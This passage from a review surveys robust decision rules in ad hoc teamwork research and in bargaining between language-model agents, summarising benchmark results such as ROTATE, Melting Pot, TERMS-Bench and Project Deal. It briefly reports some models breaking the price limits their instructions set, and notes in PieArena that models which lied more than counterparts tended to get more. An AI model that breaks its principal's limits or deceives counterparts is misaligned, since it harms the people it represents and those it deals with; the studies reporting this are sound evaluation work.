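| Always take the second object | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin every round | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once, then take what the teammate leaves | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three policies have a worst case of 0, so maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer the policy that adapts to its teammate over the one that ignores it.

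One fix is to consider only competent teammates, those with whom some partner could earn at least a chosen amount *K*. This removes the saboteur, and the policies' worst-case earnings become 0, 5 and 9.5. The other fix is to minimise the largest regret. Nobody can earn anything with the saboteur, so every policy has zero regret with it and it no longer affects the choice. Either way, the agent picks the third policy.

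Each repair has a weakness. The first needs a designer to choose *K*. The second excludes hopeless teammates but not merely bad ones, as another example from Wang and colleagues shows. With teammate X, the agent earns 5 whatever it does, so its regret is always zero. With teammate Y, it earns 1 from one action and 0 from the other. A search for the teammate that causes the most regret therefore selects Y, although every agent does worse with Y than with X.

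### Letting an adversary choose the partners

A common way to train an agent for strangers is to build a pool of partners and pair the agent with each equally often. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead let an adversary decide how often each partner turns up. If *U*(*π*, *σ*) is the agent's average score when it follows policy *π* with partner *σ*, and the adversary picks partners with probabilities *β*, the agent solves

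max over *π* of ( min over *β* of Σ *β*(*σ*)*U*(*π*, *σ*) ).

This is the robust formula with the pool of training partners as the set of possibilities. The pool includes a copy of the agent itself. Von Neumann's theorem applies because the average score is linear in the adversary's probabilities and in the agent's mixture of deterministic policies. The game therefore has a value, and its solution has the highest guaranteed score over every mix of the training partners. A second version replaces scores with regrets, which the adversary maximises and the agent minimises.

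Training alternates between improving the agent's policy for the current mix of partners and shifting the mix towards partners with whom the agent scores badly or has high regret. The regret version takes more computation because it requires an estimate of the best possible score with each partner. In the main experiment, each estimate took 10 million steps of play, which comes to 100 million for ten partners, compared with 40 million for training the agent itself.

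The guarantee covers only partners in the pool, so Villin and colleagues extend it to partners that resemble them. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities and taking the situation where this sum is largest. Suppose every partner the agent may meet is within ε of one in the pool. Its worst score with them is then less than

ε*T*²*r* / 2

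below its worst score in training, where *T* is the number of steps and *r* the largest reward in a single step. For regret, the allowance is twice as large.

This guarantee is weak in practice. Villin and colleagues tested it in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 4 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. They drew 512 new partners within 0.5 of the nine training partners, so a new partner's chance of cooperating could differ from a training partner's by up to 0.25. The formula then allows a loss of 11.25, although the agent's guaranteed total was only 3 and no total can be below 0. The allowed loss grows with the square of *T*, so the guarantee is even weaker for longer tasks.

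The actual results were better than the formula requires. The table shows totals with the new partners.

| Training method | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimise the worst regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Each partner equally often | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The agent in the first row mostly defects and secures 3, the security level of this game. When two copies of it defect throughout, each gets 3 instead of the 12 they could have had, which would account for the regret of 9. The adversary had paired it with a constant defector so often that it never learned how to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same guarantee with less regret. For example, a policy that defects in the first round and then copies the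 partner's previous move also secures 3 against any partner, and it earns 10 against tit-for-tat, compared with 7 for constant defection.

Their larger experiment used a cooking game in which two players prepare tomato soup and both receive 20 points for each delivery. The researchers trained ten partners that differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and about losses, then trained ten more in the same way from a different random seed and kept these for testing. A second set of test partners came from Melting Pot, a suite of games with hidden test partners. Scores combine results from two kitchen layouts.

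| Training method | Lowest, training partners | Average, new partners | Lowest, new partners | Average, Melting Pot | Lowest, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst score | 225 | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
| Minimise the worst regret | 144 | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| Each partner equally often | 97 | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Copies of itself only | 16 | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

Training for the worst score did best in every column, but caution is only part of the reason. It also beat equal sampling on the average score with the training partners, 267 to 210, even though equal sampling is designed to maximise that average. Villin and colleagues think the shifting mix of partners works like a curriculum, and found that it sped up learning. Equal sampling failed to make progress with at least one partner in one of the kitchens. The researchers also suspect that the regret version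 suffered from poor estimates of the best possible scores.

The guarantee did not carry over well to new partners. The worst score fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with others made by the same method. An agent's worst result with known partners can therefore be a poor predictor of its worst result with strangers, even when nobody designed them to be difficult.

### Building teammates that are difficult but competent

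In ROTATE, the adversary creates new teammates instead of choosing from a finished pool. It looks for a teammate with whom the agent does badly although another partner would do well. Wang and colleagues call this gap cooperative regret:

cooperative regret = score of the teammate with its best response − score of the teammate with the agent.

To keep the adversary from producing teammates like Y, ROTATE adds a bonus of *λ* times the first term. Let *H* be the highest score any team can reach and *L* the lowest score a teammate can force on the agent. A teammate that maximises the combined objective can then score at least

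(*λH* + *L*) / (*λ* + 1)

with its best response. If *H* is 100, *L* is 0 and *λ* is 3, for instance, some partner could earn at least 75 with it. In the example with X and Y, any *λ* above 1/4 makes the adversary choose X.

This leaves a loophole. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the session if a partner comes too close. A partner that knows to keep its distance can cook well with it, so the chef counts as competent. With any other partner, the chef soon stops and blocks the kitchen, and nobody could do better from that point. An agent in training would learn little from such a chef, because the agent's rewards stay low whatever it tries.

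ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from the middle of play. The teammate first plays with the agent, and then its best-response partner replaces the agent. If a good score is no longer possible, the teammate loses part of its bonus. In a small test game, two players each earn 1 if both choose heads or both choose tails, but either can end the game, in which case both lose 1. When the adversary maximised regret only from the start of play, its teammate was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of all situations. A large bonus measured from the start reduced the average chance of sabotage only to 21 per cent, while ROTATE brought it close to zero.

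Each ROTATE training cycle first holds the agent fixed and trains a new teammate together with its best-response partner. It then adds the teammate to a pool and trains the agent with members of the pool drawn equally often. Without the pool, the agent could forget how to work with earlier teammates, and its results were worse in five of the six test tasks. Wang and colleagues decided against always drawing the hardest teammate, because some regret is unavoidable. If the two agents fetch objects only once, no policy can suit both a teammate that takes the first object and one that takes the second.

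The six tasks were a foraging game, in which two agents collect apples on a grid, and five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. For each task, Wang and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 test teammates, some trained and some programmed by hand. They compared ROTATE with six other methods, three of which appear in the table. Fictitious Co-Play builds its pool of teammates by running ordinary team training from different random seeds and saving early and late versions. CoMeDi trains a pool whose members follow different conventions. Minimax Return repeatedly creates teammates that minimise the agent's score, so it comes closest to literal maximin. The foraging column shows the percentage of food collected, and the others show points.

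| Method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 89.5 | 175 | 252 | 83 | 116 | 107 |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145 | 168 | 72 | 112 | 104 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 77.9 | 129 | 182 | 72 | 78 | 83 |
| Minimax Return | 19.0 | 108 | 259 | 65 | 78 | 36 |

Minimax Return collected less than a quarter as much food as ROTATE. It did best only in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook has everything needed to work alone. An agent can score well there even with a useless teammate, so literal maximin suits that kitchen, just as hunting hare is safe in the stag hunt.

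Preparing for the worst teammate did not even make the agent safer in the other five tasks. In the foraging game, Minimax Return at worst reached 15 per cent of the best known score with the same teammate, while ROTATE at worst reached 79 per cent. In Forced Coordination, the figures were 16 and 47 per cent.

This seems to conflict with the cooking results of Villin and colleagues, in which training for the worst score did best. The results differ because the adversaries had different partners available. In the cooking study, the adversary chose among ten partners that had all learned to earn points in the game, so an agent could learn something from even the hardest of them. The adversary in Minimax Return could create any teammate, including ones that made success impossible.

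Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with programs trained to imitate recorded human players, but no people took part in this test. ROTATE scored between 61 and 87 per cent of what two such programs score together. Every other method fell to 50 per cent or lower in at least one kitchen, although CoMeDi and Minimax Return each beat ROTATE in some kitchens.

### Later comparisons and partners that change

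A group that includes ROTATE's developers retested it in *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library that runs many training sessions at once. The comparison gave each method the same amount of training and tried up to 140 settings for each, choosing among them using partners that appeared in neither the training nor the final test. No method was best on all five tasks. ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, and each came first at least once. Fictitious Co-Play's strong results were surprising because later methods were designed to fix its limitations. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing power.

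The library's experiments also compared plain reinforcement learning with two methods that build an explicit model of the partner. The modelling methods helped in Overcooked, where the partners take different roles, such as carrying onions and delivering dishes. They made little difference in foraging and did much worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi. A network with memory may already learn what it needs about its partner, and the extra modelling task can then interfere with earning points.

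*JaxAHT* raises a problem for every method based on regret. Some of the tested agents scored higher with a partner than that partner's supposed best response, which had trained with nobody else. Training with many partners had apparently taught the agents skills that a specialist did not discover. If the best possible score with a partner is 100 but the estimate is 80, an agent that scores 80 appears to have no regret, and training moves on even though the agent could score 20 points more. *JaxAHT* proposes using agents with broad experience to estimate best responses.

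*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that agents trained with a pool of partners adapt little to anything outside it. It tests agents that adapt during play by learning from the record of the interaction, without further training, and varies the partners and the kitchen layouts separately.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) studies a partner whose strategy changes halfway through a session. Its agent, TALENTS, keeps a belief about which kind of partner it faces. It updates this belief with a rule that aims for low regret against a sequence of best choices, so early observations cannot dominate the belief for long. When the researchers replaced this rule with one that compares the agent with a single best choice for the whole session, the agent failed to recognise the partner's new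 strategy and earned less in the second half. An agent that weights all past actions equally has the same problem when its opponent switches columns.

### Partners with interests of their own

Teammates in these cooking and foraging tasks all gain from the same success, while Melting Pot covers games in which players' interests may conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. In one game, players earn rewards for picking berries and would all rather pick than clean the river, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans it.

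A developer may train agents in the game without limit. The test then adds partners the agents have never met and allows no further training. The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. Including the partners' rewards would make the score useless in a zero-sum game, where the total is always zero. Agapiou and colleagues recommend recording the partners' rewards separately to show whether the agents do well at others' expense.

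Leibo and colleagues illustrate the scenarios with the example of a self-driving car maker that does not know how common its cars will be. In visitor scenarios, a few tested agents join a larger group of strangers and must fit in with its conventions. In resident scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and must keep cooperating with each other despite a few strangers. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. The defecting agent that Villin and colleagues trained to maximize its worst score would do badly in this third kind.

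Agents that learned to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with new partners than agents that learned to maximise their own, possibly because agents trained only with partners who serve the common good get little practice with selfish ones. The result favours self-interested training, but it is not evidence for maximin, because the self-interested agents learned from the partners they met and did not prepare for the worst possible one.

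The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 applied the same approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results. Through conversation, the agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played dilemmas such as the stag hunt as contestants on a reality show. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams could change only the surrounding program, such as its memory or how it prepared information for the model.

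Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The final test used 14 new scenarios, with different times, places and numbers of players, and with partners the teams had not seen. Most partners offered a chance to cooperate, but the organisers included some uncooperative groups to test whether agents would detect them. The best entries also faced one another.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' reference agent, called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well as it or significantly worse. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. The top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in being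 better at persuasion. The weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

More cooperative agents tended to score higher, but the contest's design made that almost inevitable. The scoring protocol rewards an agent according to how many players cooperate, and the organisers chose situations in which cooperation is beneficial. An agent that protected itself well against a cheat would get limited credit for it. Smith and colleagues also report that several teams scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final test, so some agents may have been adapted too closely to familiar partners. Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, and it sometimes produced answers that made no sense in the game, so the low average is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

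### Who makes the test partners

The main objection to all of this research is that someone has to create the unfamiliar partners, and how they do so can determine which method performs best. Villin and colleagues tested two worst-case methods, and their ranking reversed between test sets. With new partners the researchers had trained themselves, the agent that minimised regret had a lower worst regret (248) than the agent trained to maximise its worst score (266). With the Melting Pot partners, the regret-minimising agent had the higher worst regret, 187 compared with 118.

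The choice of test teammates also affected results in the ROTATE experiments. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with teammates produced by ordinary team training, the same method it uses to make its own training partners. Replacing some of the hand-programmed teammates with more of these would have raised its average score without any change to the agent. Researchers usually give each test partner equal weight, although nobody knows how common each type would be outside the laboratory.

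One reply is to agree on a standard set of partners and check its quality. *JaxAHT* provides partners for foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi, some trained by various methods and others built by hand. Some of the foraging and Overcooked partners are based on human play, including 1,299 new foraging games by 180 people. For each pair of partners, the researchers tested how well the best response to one works with the other. A poor result suggests that the two partners require different skills, but it may only mean that the response is brittle, so the researchers also trained a classifier to tell partners apart by their behaviour. They divide each score by the best known score with that partner to avoid penalising agents for having weak partners.

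Another reply is to let competitors supply partners for one another, as the final round of the Concordia contest did. Leibo and colleagues trace the idea to earlier game theory tournaments, where an entry had to play against strategies from other research groups. This keeps any single group from controlling the whole test, though entrants who know the scoring rule may still produce similar agents.

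Reporting the lowest score and the results for each type of partner also makes it harder for a favourable mix of partners to hide a failure. Wang and colleagues did both, and ROTATE had the highest worst-case score in five of the six tasks. But unlike a partner from a fixed test set, a self-interested counterpart may have reason to study the agent for weaknesses, especially if it can meet copies of the same agent many times.

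## Bargaining between AI agents

Bargaining mixes shared and opposed interests. A buyer and a seller both gain from a deal at any price between their limits, but every extra dollar for one comes from the other. Each side's limit, called its reservation price, is the worst price it would accept. If a seller's reservation price is *r*, a sale at price *p* is worth *p* − *r* to the seller, and no sale is worth 0.

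The buyer can refuse every offer, so no strategy guarantees the seller more than 0, its payoff from no deal. A seller that never offers or accepts a price below its limit *r* is guaranteed at least 0. Its security level is therefore 0, and every strategy that respects the limit is maximin. Maximin rules out deals below *r* but doesn't determine what price to ask for, since a seller can satisfy it by taking the first offer above *r* or by demanding a price no buyer would pay.

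The reservation price *r* reflects the seller's alternatives. If an item cost the seller 40 but another buyer will pay 60 for it, *r* is 60. The seller can raise *r* by finding a better alternative before it starts to bargain. The guarantee assumes that bargaining is free. If every round costs the seller 1, a buyer can drag out the talks and then refuse, leaving the seller with a loss, so the seller can secure 0 only by not bargaining.

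### Choosing a price for a single offer

Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer values the item at some amount *V* between 50 and 150 and accepts any price up to *V*. If *V* is below 60, the seller gets 0 at any price of 60 or more, so all these prices have the same worst case. A price below 60 could lead to a sale at a loss. Maximin therefore rules out prices below 60 and allows all the others.

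Minimax regret narrows the choice to one price. If *V* is at least *p*, the seller could have charged *V*, so it misses *V* − *p*, which is at most 150 − *p*. If *V* is below *p*, the sale fails and the seller misses a gain of up to *p* − 60. The larger of these two maximums is smallest when they are equal, at a price of 105, where the regret is at most 45.

A seller that considers every value between 50 and 150 equally likely arrives at the same price. The buyer accepts *p* with probability (150 − *p*)/100, so the seller's average gain is

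(*p* − 60)(150 − *p*)/100,

which is also highest at 105.

| Price | Guaranteed gain | Largest regret | Chance of a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 70 | 70% | 14 |
| 105 | 0 | 45 | 45% | 20.25 |
| 130 | 0 | 70 | 20% | 14 |
| 150 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0 |

The two methods agree only because the seller considers every value equally likely. If it instead thinks the value is three times as likely to be below 100 as above, with every value in each half equally likely, its best price falls to about 88, while minimax regret still gives 105. If the seller can randomise, it can cut its largest expected regret to about 33 by drawing a price between 93 and 150, with lower prices more likely.

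At a price of 105, the seller loses every buyer whose value lies between 60 and 105, half of those who could have traded at a gain. A second, lower offer could win some of them back, but buyers who expect one have a reason to refuse the first. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can avoid all such losses if each side's limit is private, both sides are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal.

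### Do language models keep to their limits?

A reservation price protects an agent only if the agent keeps to it under pressure. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum for 400 of the items, and no price suited both sides for the other 200.

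The negotiations lasted up to ten rounds. The models sent binding offers separately from their messages, so it was clear which prices counted. Their instructions stated the limit, prohibited any deal beyond it and required them to calculate their gain before deciding.

When a deal was possible, every model broke its own limit less than 1 per cent of the time. When no deal was possible, buyers did so in at most 0.4 per cent of negotiations, but GPT-4.1 as a seller went below its limit 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9 per cent, while o3 never did.

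In these scenarios, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke their limits only when selling to o3, which these averages do not show. Each seller met each buyer 200 times. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 broke its limit in 23 negotiations (11.5 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 (9.5 per cent). A developer who had tested either model only against the other four buyers would have found no violations in 800 negotiations.

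Newer models did better, but against easier counterparts. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which language models haggle with programs whose limits and habits the researchers control. The 13 models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each took part in 600 negotiations in which no acceptable deal existed, and only one of these 7,800 negotiations ended in a deal. Some models offered or accepted prices beyond their limits more often, including Qwen3.6-Plus in 2.1 per cent of all its negotiations and Grok 4.20 in 1.5 per cent. The programs may also have been less persuasive than o3.

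A deal with several terms is harder to check because the agent has to work out what the whole package is worth. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases from an MBA negotiation course, such as a job offer with a salary, a start date and a bonus. GPT-5.2's calculations were always correct, but GPT-4.1's were correct only 5.4 per cent of the time. Even so, GPT-4.1 got at least its no-deal payoff 97.8 per cent of the time, and most models did so every time. These rates are somewhat inflated because the study had already excluded models that failed to walk away when no deal was possible.

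When agents bargain only over price, ordinary software can block any offer or acceptance beyond the limit, so the developer doesn't have to trust the model to stay within it. With several terms, the software also needs a formula for the value of the package, which the owner may find difficult to write down.

### Opening high and conceding

Agents that all respect their limits can still earn very different amounts. Bergemann and colleagues measured how the two sides split the gain from each deal. For instance, if the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, a price of 90 gives the seller 30 of the 40 available, or 75 per cent. In the last two columns of the table, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

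| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

o3 had both the largest shares and the highest deal rates, 98.0 per cent as buyer and 95.6 per cent as seller, although a tough negotiator might be expected to lose more deals. When selling, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin per round.

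With a cost of 60, a seller that followed o3's averages would ask 182, 115, 85 and 71. One that opened at twice its cost and gave up 43 per cent of its margin per round, roughly as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, would ask 120, 94, 79 and 71. Both reach 71 after three concessions, but the o3 pattern asks for more at each step before that. A buyer with a high limit may accept early and pay more, while one with a low limit can still get a deal later. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination. As a seller, o3 took 88 per cent of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent when selling to a copy of itself.

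The method works best on impatient buyers. A buyer that expects the price to fall can wait, and Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations which found that more patient buyers paid less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least patient buyer in the tournament, gave up two thirds of its remaining margin per round, yet it closed deals only 86.4 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any buyer.

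Five models are too few to prove that high openings caused these results, since the models differ in many other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as o3 with ordinary openings and slow concessions, although it had the lowest deal rate of any seller. The instructions also recommended aggressive openings and shrinking concessions, so o3 may have succeeded partly because it followed this good advice more closely than the other models.

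Bergemann and colleagues had difficulty training models to both bargain firmly and close deals. After they trained two small Qwen3 models on transcripts of stronger play, the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reduced their share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish walking away sensibly from accepting a bad deal.

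### Simple rules against six kinds of counterpart

A fixed rule for making concessions needs no model of the counterpart. Zhang and colleagues tested three such rules, which give up 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to the agent's limit with each offer. In all negotiations where a deal was possible, the rules earned 27, 29 and 39 per cent of the available gain, respectively. Twelve of the 13 language models earned between 52 and 69 per cent, and the other, GPT-4o-mini, earned 19 per cent.

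The counterpart programs come in six types. Candid and taciturn counterparts act mainly on their own limit, urgency and attitude, but only candid ones reveal their attitude in their messages. Expressive and strategic counterparts react strongly to the agent's recent offers, and expressive ones reveal their attitude while strategic ones keep their messages neutral, as taciturn ones do. Stochastic counterparts make erratic offers and send unreliable signals, and adversarial ones bargain hard and apply pressure. The table shows the percentage of the available gain each agent earned in ordinary negotiations, in which the counterpart was not in an unusual hurry. Most figures have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

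| Counterpart | 1% rule | 30% rule | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 21.3 | 37.5 | 19.0 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Taciturn | 28.2 | 37.7 | 23.0 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Expressive | 25.3 | 37.1 | 16.7 | 53.0 | 64.8 |
| Strategic | 27.5 | 38.7 | 23.4 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Stochastic | 32.0 | 38.9 | 13.7 | 59.6 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial | 19.1 | 40.0 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 57.8 |

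The 30 per cent rule earned nearly the same against every type of counterpart, much as a maximin strategy does in a zero-sum game. Claude Opus 4.7's results varied more, but its worst result was still well above the rule's best. GPT-5.4 also did better than the rule against every type, although its lead against adversarial counterparts is within the margin of error.

The 1 per cent rule was the firmest and did worst, which may seem surprising given o3's success. But it was firm only in its own offers, and an agent gains little by refusing to lower its price if it then accepts the other side's. The rule ended 61 per cent of all its negotiations by accepting the counterpart's price, and the counterpart accepted its price in only 0.1 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.7, these figures were 13 and 52 per cent.

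GPT-4o-mini's results show that security is a poor measure of how well an agent negotiates. The model never broke its limit in 1,800 negotiations, so its play was perfect by the maximin standard, but it closed only 52 per cent of the possible deals and broke off most of its negotiations itself.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues had models buy goods for a merchant, with the resale value and other costs known. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule in the same situations. GPT-4o-mini walked away 66 per cent of the time, yet lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. When each period and each round of bargaining also cost money, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions, while the five strongest models never went bankrupt.

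### Warmth and reputation

If too much caution leads to failed negotiations, friendliness may help. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

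Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade one term for another, they also earned more overall. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, warm agents had claimed less value than cold ones, and dominant agents had claimed more. Warm agents' higher overall earnings therefore came from reaching agreement more often, not from better terms.

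This advantage may be smaller for newer models. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini failed to close almost half of the possible deals, while the other 12 models each closed at least 95 per cent, so they had fewer failures for warmth to prevent. The competition also did not vary warmth by itself, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

Hard bargaining can also hurt an agent in later negotiations. In *PieArena*, models that captured more of the gain tended to receive lower reputation ratings. Most models' ratings were between 0.55 and 0.65, and a rating 0.1 below the counterpart's was associated with a share about 2.3 percentage points larger. Models that lied more than their counterparts also tended to get somewhat more. An agent that expects to deal with the same party again might do better to accept less.

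### Knowing what the counterpart wants

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about in exchange for something valuable. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with a car sale that covered ten terms, including price, model, colour and warranty. Qwen3-235B played both buyers and sellers, who had different priorities in each negotiation. Neither side, one side or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with 100 negotiations per condition.

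Outcome scores ran from 0, the agent's no-deal payoff, to 1, its ideal contract. The no-deal payoff was set equal to that of the worst contract within the agent's permitted range, so a maximin agent could have accepted almost any contract.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
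| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list only to the seller did not help the seller, whose score fell by 0.044 while the buyer's rose by 0.069. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If so, counting failed negotiations as zero would increase the seller's loss to about 0.07 and leave the buyer with no gain.

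The models had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to read the negotiators' reasoning and compare their stated beliefs with the other side's true priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for accuracy. Informed sellers learned more slowly, but they too were much more accurate than uninformed sellers. This is a modest achievement, since the informed agents only had to use what their instructions told them, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

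Sellers then used what they knew to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without asking for much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the model or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price for it. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about the price.

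Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to write down, before each offer, something to give and something to ask for in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the deals more efficient. Each proposal looked sensible by itself, but the agents did not connect them into a plan.

TERMS-Bench suggests that some of this weakness persisted in models from 2026. All 13 models earned 1 to 6 percentage points less from counterparts whose messages revealed their attitude than from those who stayed neutral. The messages never affected the counterpart's prices, so a model could have ignored them without earning less. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The gap shrank when the negotiations were about real Amazon products with known market prices, perhaps because the models could rely on those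 prices instead.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better information would close the gap between the models and a program that knew how the counterparts worked. Giving the models an exact probability estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1 per cent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18 per cent for Grok 4.20. Telling them the true values closed all of it. These models made little use of probabilities, which are usually all an agent has when it meets an unknown counterpart.

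The results may differ from the car sale because the agents learned different things. A seller that knows a buyer's highest price knows almost exactly what to ask for, while a seller with a list of priorities still has to work out a series of trades. The models were also newer, so the two studies do not show which difference mattered more.

Information helps more reliably when the aim is to enlarge the total gain. In the car sale, the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both sides had the lists. Zhu and colleagues gave models an aid that tracked both sides' aims and set a plan for each round. Unlike the written trades in the car sale, it carried information from one round to the next. Each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, and the joint gain was measured on a scale where pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874. The aid raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.754 to 0.860 and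 Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903, but GPT-5 only from 0.960 to 0.970.

### When one agent is stronger

A weaker agent can keep to its limit and still lose most of the gain to a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.6 per cent of the gain when it bought from o3, while o3 got 61.8 per cent when it bought from DeepSeek V3. People can also be the weaker side. When MBA students sold a property to GPT-5 in *PieArena*, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the gain. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students took 54 per cent just after being coached specifically for it, not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

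Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how unequal agents bargain over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then bargained over more than 500 items without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

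For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A seller who set a minimum of $30 and received $38 cannot know that another agent would have gotten $65.

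Instructions to bargain hard did not help much. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the instructions had no significant effect on what sellers received. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less. This fits the tournament results, in which the opening price seemed to matter a lot, but people may also ask more for better items.

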